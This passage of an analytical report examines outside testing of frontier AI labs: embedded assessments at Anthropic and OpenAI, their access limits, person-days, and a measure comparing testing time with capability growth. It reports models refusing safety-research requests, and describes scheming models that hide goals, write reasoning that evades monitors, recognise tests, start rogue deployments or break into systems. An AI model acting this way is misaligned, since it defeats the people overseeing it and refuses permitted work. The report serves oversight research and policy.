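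Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator who has access only to the model can't test those procedures.

Assessors can also miss problems that appear during training. Apollo Research reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and nobody can follow its reasoning. Both could be true of the finished model but not of an earlier checkpoint. For example, a developer might notice alarming reasoning halfway through training and respond by training the model on more pleasant examples. Each such fix is reasonable, but after enough of them the model may just have learned to write reasoning that alarms nobody. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell this apart from a real improvement.

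Apollo proposes having outsiders assess training runs to catch such cases. It thinks scheming is probably easier to spot during training, but is very uncertain about this. It also doubts that developers will look hard enough themselves. They have commercial reasons to fix a model that cheats on its tasks, but a model that hides its goals well may work perfectly as a product.

An embedded assessment is meant to cover these gaps by giving outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Working on site lets evaluators use sensitive systems without the developer sending passwords over the internet, and makes it easier to follow up on surprises.

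### Assessing companies instead of releases

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving.

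METR investigated whether AI agents inside a company could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their secrets it could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft of it a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

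METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a model was being released. It expected the danger to grow over the following months and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. This way, a company that keeps its best model to itself can receive the same scrutiny as one that releases a model every month. In a record of testing effort, the entry for such an exercise covers an evaluator, a company and a period rather than a single model.

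The pilot's terms were generous to the companies. Any of them could leave without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether any company left besides the four that stayed to the end. METR also said that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing all this. But an evaluator who works inside a company's offices will probably feel even more pressure to stay on good terms with it.

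### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded assessment went from a first pilot to a public promise in about six months. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to it as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

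Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Altman's because, on a plain reading, a developer could keep it by giving an evaluator an API key for ten days.

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A week later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

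Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified.

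Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The working conditions may be similar, but a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

The new terms are better than METR's earlier ones, under which Anthropic could veto a review, but they are largely untested. For the November assessment of AI research, METR reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

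### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The company had signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

| Assessor | Subject | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Publishing what employees say requires OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
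| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and cheating | No publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models in training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within its chosen training run and can query checkpoints, read training records and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. As far as public documents show, no outside evaluator had this much access to a training run in earlier pre-release tests.

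Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for the computing power but not for the work, and the people Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

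The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because outsiders know least about these models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on an unreleased one, the committee would hear about it, but Transluce could tell the public only that the restrictions had affected its conclusions.

Apollo's six-person team will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The team plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding looks bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential to the agreement.

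### The gap between the pledge and the terms

Critics responded within two days. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about safety is unlikely to come to them.

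Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident before OpenAI fired him, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise". Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad answered that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

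The critics are right that OpenAI did not keep Altman's promise, because few employees need their employer's permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangements may satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited, but sees the company's silence about Altman's stronger pledge as a sign that it is backing away from that pledge. Mowshowitz is still glad the programme exists, because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up and the assessors are credible.

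How much the limits matter depends on the claim. Transluce can learn a good deal about the quality of a test by reading it and running it. But a small sample can't support Apollo's claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because that claim covers everything the models did. If models attempted subversion in five conversations and an assessor sees a random 10% of all the records, the chance that the sample contains none of the five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In that case the assessor would find nothing, even with perfect methods and unlimited time. If OpenAI chooses the records, the chance could be higher or lower, and the assessor has no way to calculate it.

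### What better terms would include

Charnock, who also led the paper on access levels, wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* with colleagues at GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, and elsewhere. They set out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make, and recommend an answer to each:

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal AI agents; their permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
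| Sources of information | Systems, staff, documents | All of them, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| Length | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer likes, at regular intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Ongoing, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreed in advance |
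| Publication | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Serious concerns | No procedure, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

Under these recommendations, a developer must give evaluators any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them. By contrast, OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests, though publishing the refusals should put some pressure on the company.

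Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because capabilities are advancing fast and because it lets evaluators check whether a fix keeps working. Quarterly reports suit that pace much better than annual ones. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons grow by about 80% in a quarter and tenfold in a year, so an annual report could describe models the company had long since replaced.

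But continuous assessment takes a lot of people. Putting a team of six at each of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft would take 30 evaluators, and METR has only about 35 employees in total. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluation organizations may have to take staff away from pre-release testing, but expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time.

Developers also worry that outside assessors may overhear trade secrets. A waiting period before assessors can join a competitor would help protect those secrets, and some American bank examiners face a one-year restriction of this kind. It is harder to remove the risk that a court will order a developer to hand over an assessor's report. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer that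 invites evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

To ease these worries, the paper suggests, among other measures, an exit clause that lets the developer withdraw before the findings are published. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company withdraw if the findings were bad, and the published reports would then make the industry look safer than it was. If developers insist on such a clause, evaluators should at least be free to say that a developer had used it.

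More than 100 people, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. Some of the signatories, such as Transluce's chief executive, run organisations that would gain from the access it calls for. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. The developer doesn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
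- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect specific interests such as security or privacy.
- The developer can't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
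- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff one to one.

OpenAI's programme does best on the second condition, because its four organisations work on different subjects. It falls short on access, and the ban on publishing results about internal models goes well beyond a short delay for redactions. Goodfire's independence is also debatable, because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Mowshowitz cites a report that it turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

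The signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers. This seems right, because even an excellent embedded team asks the public to trust its interpretation of evidence that few others can see.

### Person-days planned and person-days worked

The planned work is much larger than the early pilots. METR's March 2026 exercise at Anthropic took about 15 person-days. Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. That is about 87 weekdays each, or around 500 person-days in total after subtracting holidays.

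| Assessment | People | Length | Person-days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, monitoring systems | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 | Finished |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | At least 2 | 6 days | At least 12 | Finished |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, monitoring systems | 2 | 3 weeks | 30 | Finished |
| METR at Anthropic, AI research | 2.5 full-time equivalent | 11 weeks | 138 | Finished |
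| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 | No end date announced | Up to about 126 a month | Under way |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | About 500 | Planned |

The figure for the Hugging Face investigation assumes at least one person from each organisation, and the monthly figure for METR's team assumes that all six work at Anthropic full time.

The largest finished assessment in the table took 138 person-days, about nine times the 15 spent on the March pilot. The 500 person-days listed for November are 33 times the pilot's total, but they are planned, not completed. The two projects also involve different companies and subjects, so comparing them is not a good way to measure growth in embedded effort. METR published the 138-person-day assessment on 5 November. If its eleven weeks were consecutive, the work began by about 20 August, before the September pledges.

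Person-days are also a poor guide to results when access differs. METR's lone evaluator at Anthropic had access to the live monitoring systems and found several unknown vulnerabilities. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had more material than they could read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Doubling their time would have let them read more of the material but would not have given them the access they lacked.

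Apollo's plan could run into the same problem on a larger scale. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI regarded the job as limited to one part of one model's training. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. If that scope stands, Apollo could still work all 500 person-days but leave most of its four claims largely unexamined.

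Even without that dispute, the six people could have done little of the work by 4 December. If they had all started on the day of the announcement, they would have worked at most 90 person-days by then. Apollo had not yet published either of its reports. The figure of 500 is therefore evidence of what OpenAI and Apollo intended in November, and a record of testing effort should list it in a separate column from completed work. Another column could list the access that evaluators requested and the developer refused, which Transluce has promised to report.

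Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and method matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Solaiman also stressed repeatable tests, which are particularly useful for measuring whether testing keeps pace with capability. An investigation built around one incident may teach a company a great deal, but nobody can run it again six months later to see whether things have improved.

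Some of the new embedded work may also replace older work. If the six METR researchers at Anthropic would otherwise have spent their time on pre-release tests, not all of their person-days there are additional. Counting embedded assessments without checking what the same evaluators stopped doing would overstate the growth in effort.

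## Comparing growth in effort with growth in capability

Effort elasticity puts growth in testing and growth in capability into one number. If E₁ and C₁ are the effort and capability for an earlier model, and E₂ and C₂ those for a later one, then

elasticity = log(E₂ / E₁) / log(C₂ / C₁)

The ratio is the same in any logarithm base. Base 2 is the easiest to picture, because the numerator is then the number of times effort has doubled, and the denominator is the number of times capability has doubled.

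| Elasticity | When capability doubles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Effort falls | At −1, 10 days become 5 |
| 0 | Effort stays the same | 10 days stay 10 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Effort grows, but more slowly than capability | At 0.5, 10 days become 14 |
| 1 | Effort doubles too | 10 days become 20 |
| Above 1 | Effort grows faster than capability | At 1.5, 10 days become 28 |

An elasticity of 1 is a reference point, not a target. An evaluator that can reuse its tests may do good work at 0.5, while one that must build much longer tasks for each new model may fall behind even at 1.

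The formula works only when the later model is the more capable one. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. If evaluators had spent less time on Opus 4.8 than on that stronger model, the formula would divide one negative number by another and give a positive elasticity, as if effort had grown. It is better to compare each frontier model with the previous frontier model and leave out the releases in between.

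### The AI Security Institute and Claude Opus

The UK AI Security Institute had about six working days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Over the same step, the time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, according to Cotra. So

elasticity = log(3/6) / log(12/5) = −0.69 / 0.88 ≈ −0.8

At that rate, the institute's time falls by about 42% with each doubling of capability. To reach an elasticity of 1, it would have needed more than 14 working days with Opus 4.6.

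The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 stays fixed at five hours, the elasticity could be almost anything below zero:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Growth since Opus 4.5 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 1.06 times | −12 |
| 12 hours | 2.4 times | −0.8 |
| 66 hours | 13.2 times | −0.3 |

The institute's time halved, so the elasticity is negative whenever Opus 4.6 is the more capable model, which is true across the interval. The size of the elasticity varies widely because the formula divides by a number close to zero when the two models are nearly equal.

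Even the sign is a little less certain than the table implies. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. If that widening applies on a log scale and equally at both ends, the lower end for Opus 4.6 drops to about 4.4 hours, below the estimate for Opus 4.5. But it is hard to believe that Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5, given its results on longer tasks. Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

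A more basic problem is that a longer horizon may not keep meaning the same thing. Cotra suspects that the concept starts to lose its meaning at several weeks of work, because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces. If an AI agent that can do 80-hour tasks could also manage much larger projects by dividing them up, its measured horizon would rise sharply after a modest improvement. Any elasticity based on that horizon would then shrink towards zero, whatever evaluators did. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need, which would slow the measured horizon's growth.

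The choice of scale also matters for older models. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, so a comparison that starts from a three-minute horizon overstates the gain in capability. Any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order preserves the sign of an elasticity, which is another reason to trust the sign more than the size.

An elasticity of −0.8 also does not mean that the institute learned proportionally less. It reported three main findings on each model. For example, it found that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of requests for help with safety research, compared with about 60% for the two earlier models. The institute could move fast partly because it had a method ready, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applied to four models. Reusing a method lowers the measured elasticity without reducing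 scrutiny, as long as the method still works on the new model.

### METR and OpenAI

METR's work on OpenAI's models gives a longer series. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR's horizon estimates at release were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2 hours 42 minutes. The first row of the table is based on an assumed horizon of between 30 minutes and an hour for GPT-4.5.

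| Step | Weekdays | Growth in horizon | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 5 to 15–17 | 2.3–4.6 times | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 10–15 to 15–17 | 1.5 times | 0 to 1.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 15–17 to 9–10 | 1.2 times | −3.8 to −2.4 |

From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, the time METR had for testing grew at roughly the same pace as capability. The estimates for o3 to GPT-5 vary mostly because METR and OpenAI differ on how long METR had with o3. METR described both evaluations as taking three weeks, which would mean its testing time did not grow. If OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 refers to calendar days, METR's testing time grew faster than capability.

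The elasticity of −2.4 in the last row looks dramatic because the horizon rose by only 18% while METR's time fell from three weeks to two. It would be −1.6 if the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were 15 minutes longer, and −5.8 if it were 15 minutes shorter. The drop in time was real, but an elasticity is a poor way to describe it.

The starting point can even change the sign of the elasticity. It is 0.3 to 0.7 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but about −0.7 from o3 to the same model, using METR's own figures in weeks. Anyone who quotes a single figure should explain why they chose that starting point.

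Both horizons in a ratio should also come from the same version of METR's task suite. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it did not re-estimate any model from before 2023. According to its list of updates, METR also changed some published figures in March 2026 to correct a statistical mistake, so the date someone read a figure matters too.

### Why pooled comparisons mislead

METR had 15 weekdays with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and the AI Security Institute had three with Opus 4.6 the next winter. These two figures give an elasticity of about −1, mostly because they come from different evaluators working with different companies. Neither organisation's testing time fell by four fifths over that period.

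Suppose that an evaluator's time with a model is

E = a × Cᵉ

where e is the elasticity and a is a constant for that evaluator and that developer. The constant covers things that change slowly, such as how long the evaluator's tests take, how much help the developer's engineers give and what the contract allows. In a ratio of two windows from the same pair, a cancels out. In a ratio across pairs it doesn't, and the published windows suggest that a varies by a factor of several.

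The published record has only a handful of pairs with two usable testing windows. CAISI had a week with each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so its elasticity was zero, while the same step gives −0.8 for its British counterpart. For two more pairs, METR hasn't published horizons for all the models involved, so the table uses the general trend, with capability doubling every 3.6 to 7 months. GPT-5.5, for example, was on METR's list of models without a horizon.

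| Evaluator and developer | Models | Weekdays | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Anthropic | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 6 to 3 | −0.8 |
| CAISI, Anthropic | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 5 to 5 | 0 |
| METR, Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 5.5 | about 5 to 10 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 to 9–10 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| SecureBio, OpenAI | GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 6 to 15 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

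Only SecureBio's range reaches 1, and its figure is 0.7 under the faster recent trend. But SecureBio tests biology, while METR's horizons mostly cover software, so the comparison assumes that the two abilities grew at similar rates.

The institute's later experience with Claude Mythos 5.1 can't go in the table because the institute had no access before release, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding a small constant, such as one day, to every window would produce a number, but the result would depend on the constant chosen. The case therefore has to be reported as a loss of access instead of a number.

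Staying within one pair doesn't remove every problem, because an evaluator's job can change. By July 2026 the institute was also testing Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. A week of cyber range testing takes as much time as a week of sabotage testing but measures something different.

### Effort per release, per year and per doubling

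So far the unit of comparison has been a single release, but developers now release models so often that this unit has become unstable. Between 28 May and the end of November 2026, Anthropic published at least six system cards, including one for Opus 4.8 and one for Opus 5. Opus 5 was less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, and Anthropic judged its biological risk to be no higher. An evaluator would be right to spend less time on models like these.

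The table follows an invented evaluator that spends 60 days a year on one company's models:

| | Releases | Days per release | Days per year | Doublings of capability | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 20 | 60 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 10 | 60 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Year 3 | 6 | 10 | 60 | 3.3 | 18 |

In year 2 the company splits the same progress into twice as many releases, so days per release halve even though the evaluator does as much work as before. In year 3 capability's doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, and only the last column shows that the evaluator is now falling behind.

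METR's work for OpenAI shows the same effect in real data. METR spent 15–17 weekdays with GPT-5, which was a bit more than half a doubling beyond o3, so its effort was 26–30 weekdays per doubling. It spent 9–10 weekdays with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which added about a quarter of a doubling, or 37–41 weekdays per doubling. METR's effort therefore fell sharply per release but rose by at least a quarter per doubling. These figures are noisy because the capability gains between releases are small, and they would be more reliable if measured over a year or more.

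METR's published access windows for OpenAI's models totaled nine weekdays in 2024 and 39–47 in 2025. The total grew more than fourfold while time horizons grew about 3.3 times a year, so the annual elasticity was slightly above 1. I would not rely on this estimate, because the 2024 total comes from a single release and any evaluation without a published window counts as zero. I can't calculate a total for 2026 because METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol didn't give the length of access.

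Constant effort per doubling is a much weaker standard than an elasticity of 1. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, an evaluator with 20 days per model would need about 200 days per model a year later to keep the elasticity at 1. No developer that releases a model every month or two could allow that much time, so the evaluator would need more people working at once. Constant effort per doubling requires no growth in effort as long as the pace of progress stays the same. This standard is sufficient if each doubling takes the same effort to check. METR's need for ever longer tasks suggests that each doubling takes more effort than the last, so the right standard probably lies between the two.

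When assessments take place inside companies, calendar time is a more natural unit than the release for measuring effort. If evaluators published the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend, a reader could add up the person-days in them without deciding what counts as a release.

### Would a single index work?

A single score for testing effort would be easy to chart against capability, but someone has to decide how much each input counts. Suppose an evaluator's testing window halves while its team doubles. In an index that multiplies the two inputs, with a weight of 60% on the window and 40% on the team, effort falls by 13%. With the weights swapped, it rises by 15%. Nobody has evidence that would settle the weights, so the direction of the trend depends on the judgment of whoever builds the index.

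Missing data is just as damaging. If an index has six inputs and evaluations disclose each of them 60% of the time, independently, fewer than 5% of evaluations disclose all six. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included useful details that the others left out. An index that filled such gaps with guesses would mostly track the guesses.

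The visible record also covers only a small part of the work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were internal. That leaves an average of at most about two outside evaluations per card. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, so one group's decision to skip a model could change an industry-wide index.

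The inputs also don't replace each other. Charnock and colleagues treat limited model access, limited information and short time as separate threats to an evaluation's rigour, but if the inputs are combined in a weighted average, a long testing window can make up for having no access to the model's reasoning.

An index could instead take the value of its weakest input. This handles substitution better, but it needs a common scale for comparing, for example, 15 days of testing with access to raw reasoning. Depth of access can't be placed on such a scale because its levels are only ranked. At most, this approach could produce a checklist of whether an evaluation met stated minimums for time, depth and information. A checklist is useful for a single evaluation but too coarse to show a trend.

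A profile of separate measures is better. It should list days, person-days, depth, coverage and results next to the growth in capability, and leave the gaps visible. Readers who care most about one danger can then look at the measures that matter for it. For example, a reader worried about hidden scheming might give depth more weight than days, and one worried about biological weapons might look for long trials with people.

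### Access is not evidence

A profile made up only of inputs, such as access for outside evaluators, doesn't show whether the testing produces useful evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026), published soon after the leading companies promised to let outside evaluators in, discusses how to make sure that the results are useful.

The clearest example is Apollo Research's work on Opus 4.6, which produced no evidence for or against the model's alignment but would still appear on a chart of access as one more completed evaluation.

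Evidence can also exist without reaching the public. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment removed most of the key evidence, and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Cotra argues that publishing evidence matters more than whether evaluators can verify companies' claims. In Cotra's view, published evidence, unlike a private verdict, gives companies enough detail to try each other's safety methods, brings in scientists who don't profit from faster progress, and shows which evaluators are good. METR tried to meet this standard in its report on the Hugging Face break-in. The report included an appendix on methods, but not METR's prompts or code.

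Even published evidence may not support the claim attached to it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what each safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. Batalis compares this to biology, where researchers might conclude that a drug suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it, but the cells might also be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a model that never sabotages research in a test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test.

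The objection is right that access doesn't guarantee useful evidence. Three days with a model's outputs may yield a lot or nothing. But access is still worth counting, because outside evaluators can't produce findings before release unless they have access by then. It is also much easier to check than the quality of evidence, since the developer and the evaluator can both confirm the dates. It makes sense to treat falling access as a warning, but to wait for the findings before taking reassurance from rising access.

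### Measuring results

The alternative is to measure what testing achieves. The largest attempt so far is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

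The study found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is best read as an upper limit on inaction, because the study counted a response only if the company took a specific step, such as adding a safeguard, and publicly credited the finding. It would count a developer that quietly fixed a problem the same as one that ignored it. Still, if companies regularly acted on outsiders' findings, they would have good reason to publicise it, and they documented doing so for only 25 of the 179. The study's headline figures also give no trend over time, so they can't show whether companies are becoming more responsive as models improve.

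Another measure would compare the dangers that testers find before release with those that come to light afterwards. If testing is keeping pace, the share found beforehand should hold steady or rise. This measure is close to what people want to know, but the comparison is harder to make than it looks.

Recent models look better tested because the public has had less time to find their flaws. Suppose a model has 20 serious dangers and testers find ten before release. If users find two more in the first month, testers have found 83% of the known dangers. If users have found eight in total by the end of the year, that share falls to 56%, though the testing hasn't changed. It would be fairer to compare models at the same age, such as six months after release.

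The number of people looking for flaws also changes. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, points out that there are far more potential evaluators outside AI developers than inside them, and that outsiders can respond quickly to new problems. A more popular model will therefore have more flaws found after release, even if its developer tested it just as well.

The distinction between dangers found before and after release isn't always clear either. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026, which are central to the argument of Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), happened during testing. A simple count would record such dangers as found before release, and so as successes for testing, even though they had already harmed outsiders. A better measure would be whether testers found a danger before it could harm anyone outside the company.

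Taylor, who set up CAISI, writes that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. The claim about checking capacity is too strong if it refers to resources, because evaluators' money and staff have grown. It is more plausible if it refers to results, but nobody has yet published the figures needed to test it.

One method would not have to wait for users to find the missed dangers. Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Two teams of testers could do the same with dangers. If one team finds 12, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is

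12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16 dangers, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all dangers are equally easy to find. When these assumptions fail, it is usually because the teams find the same obvious dangers and miss the subtle ones, so more than four would remain. A danger that a model hides from every tester would not affect the estimate. But a falling overlap between teams would be an early sign that testing was missing more, and it would be easy to calculate if evaluators shared their lists.

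### The record on each measure

Capability is growing quickly on every recent measure, and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is more certain than any single time-horizon estimate. But Kinniment and colleagues say capability is getting harder to measure, so future elasticities may be even less precise. The measures of testing are much more uneven than those of capability.

| Measure | What the public record shows | Confidence |
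|---|---|---|
| Days per release | Mixed: down for the AI Security Institute at Anthropic, flat for CAISI, up and then down for METR at OpenAI, up for SecureBio | Fairly high for the direction within each pair, low for any overall trend |
| Days per year | Up for METR's work on OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2025, unknown for 2026 | Low |
| People and money | Up sharply from a small base, with much of the embedded work still to come | High that they rose, low on the amount per model |
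| Depth of access | Up by about one step since 2023, and no documented access to internals before a release | Moderate |
| Coverage | All six risk areas tested for recent Claude models, but few tests with clear room left | Moderate for those models, low for the industry |
| Response to findings | A documented response to 25 of 179 significant-risk findings | Moderate, because quiet fixes don't count |
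| Dangers found before and after release | No consistent series | None |

The evidence on days per release suggests that testing has not kept pace with capability in the strict sense. The elasticity is below 1 in four of the five pairs, and in the fifth it is below 1 at the recent rate of progress. Staff and funding may have grown as fast as capability, especially since the summer of 2026, but the public figures don't show how much of that growth went to testing any particular model. The measures in the last two rows come closest to measuring whether testing is adequate, but they have the least data.

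## Rules that would tie testing to capability

In most of the world, a developer can legally give an evaluator three days with a new model, or none at all. The access windows in the public record depended on what developers chose to offer, but a rule could require them to provide access. A proportionality norm is a rule that bases the required amount or depth of testing on how capable a model is, or on how much more capable it is than earlier ones. No existing standard defines this relationship numerically, though the EU's comes closest.

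### Four standards

Four recent standards deal with outside testing: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, Illinois's SB 315, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

| Standard | Who has to follow it | Dates | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it; the AI Act binds the others too | Duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Before release, with exceptions; 20 business days given as an example |
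| AEF-1 | Nobody, unless an evaluator or developer adopts it | Published 4 December 2025 | Minimum conditions for a single evaluation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 2026 | One independent compliance audit a year |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, as a promise | Signed 9 November 2026 | "Where appropriate" |

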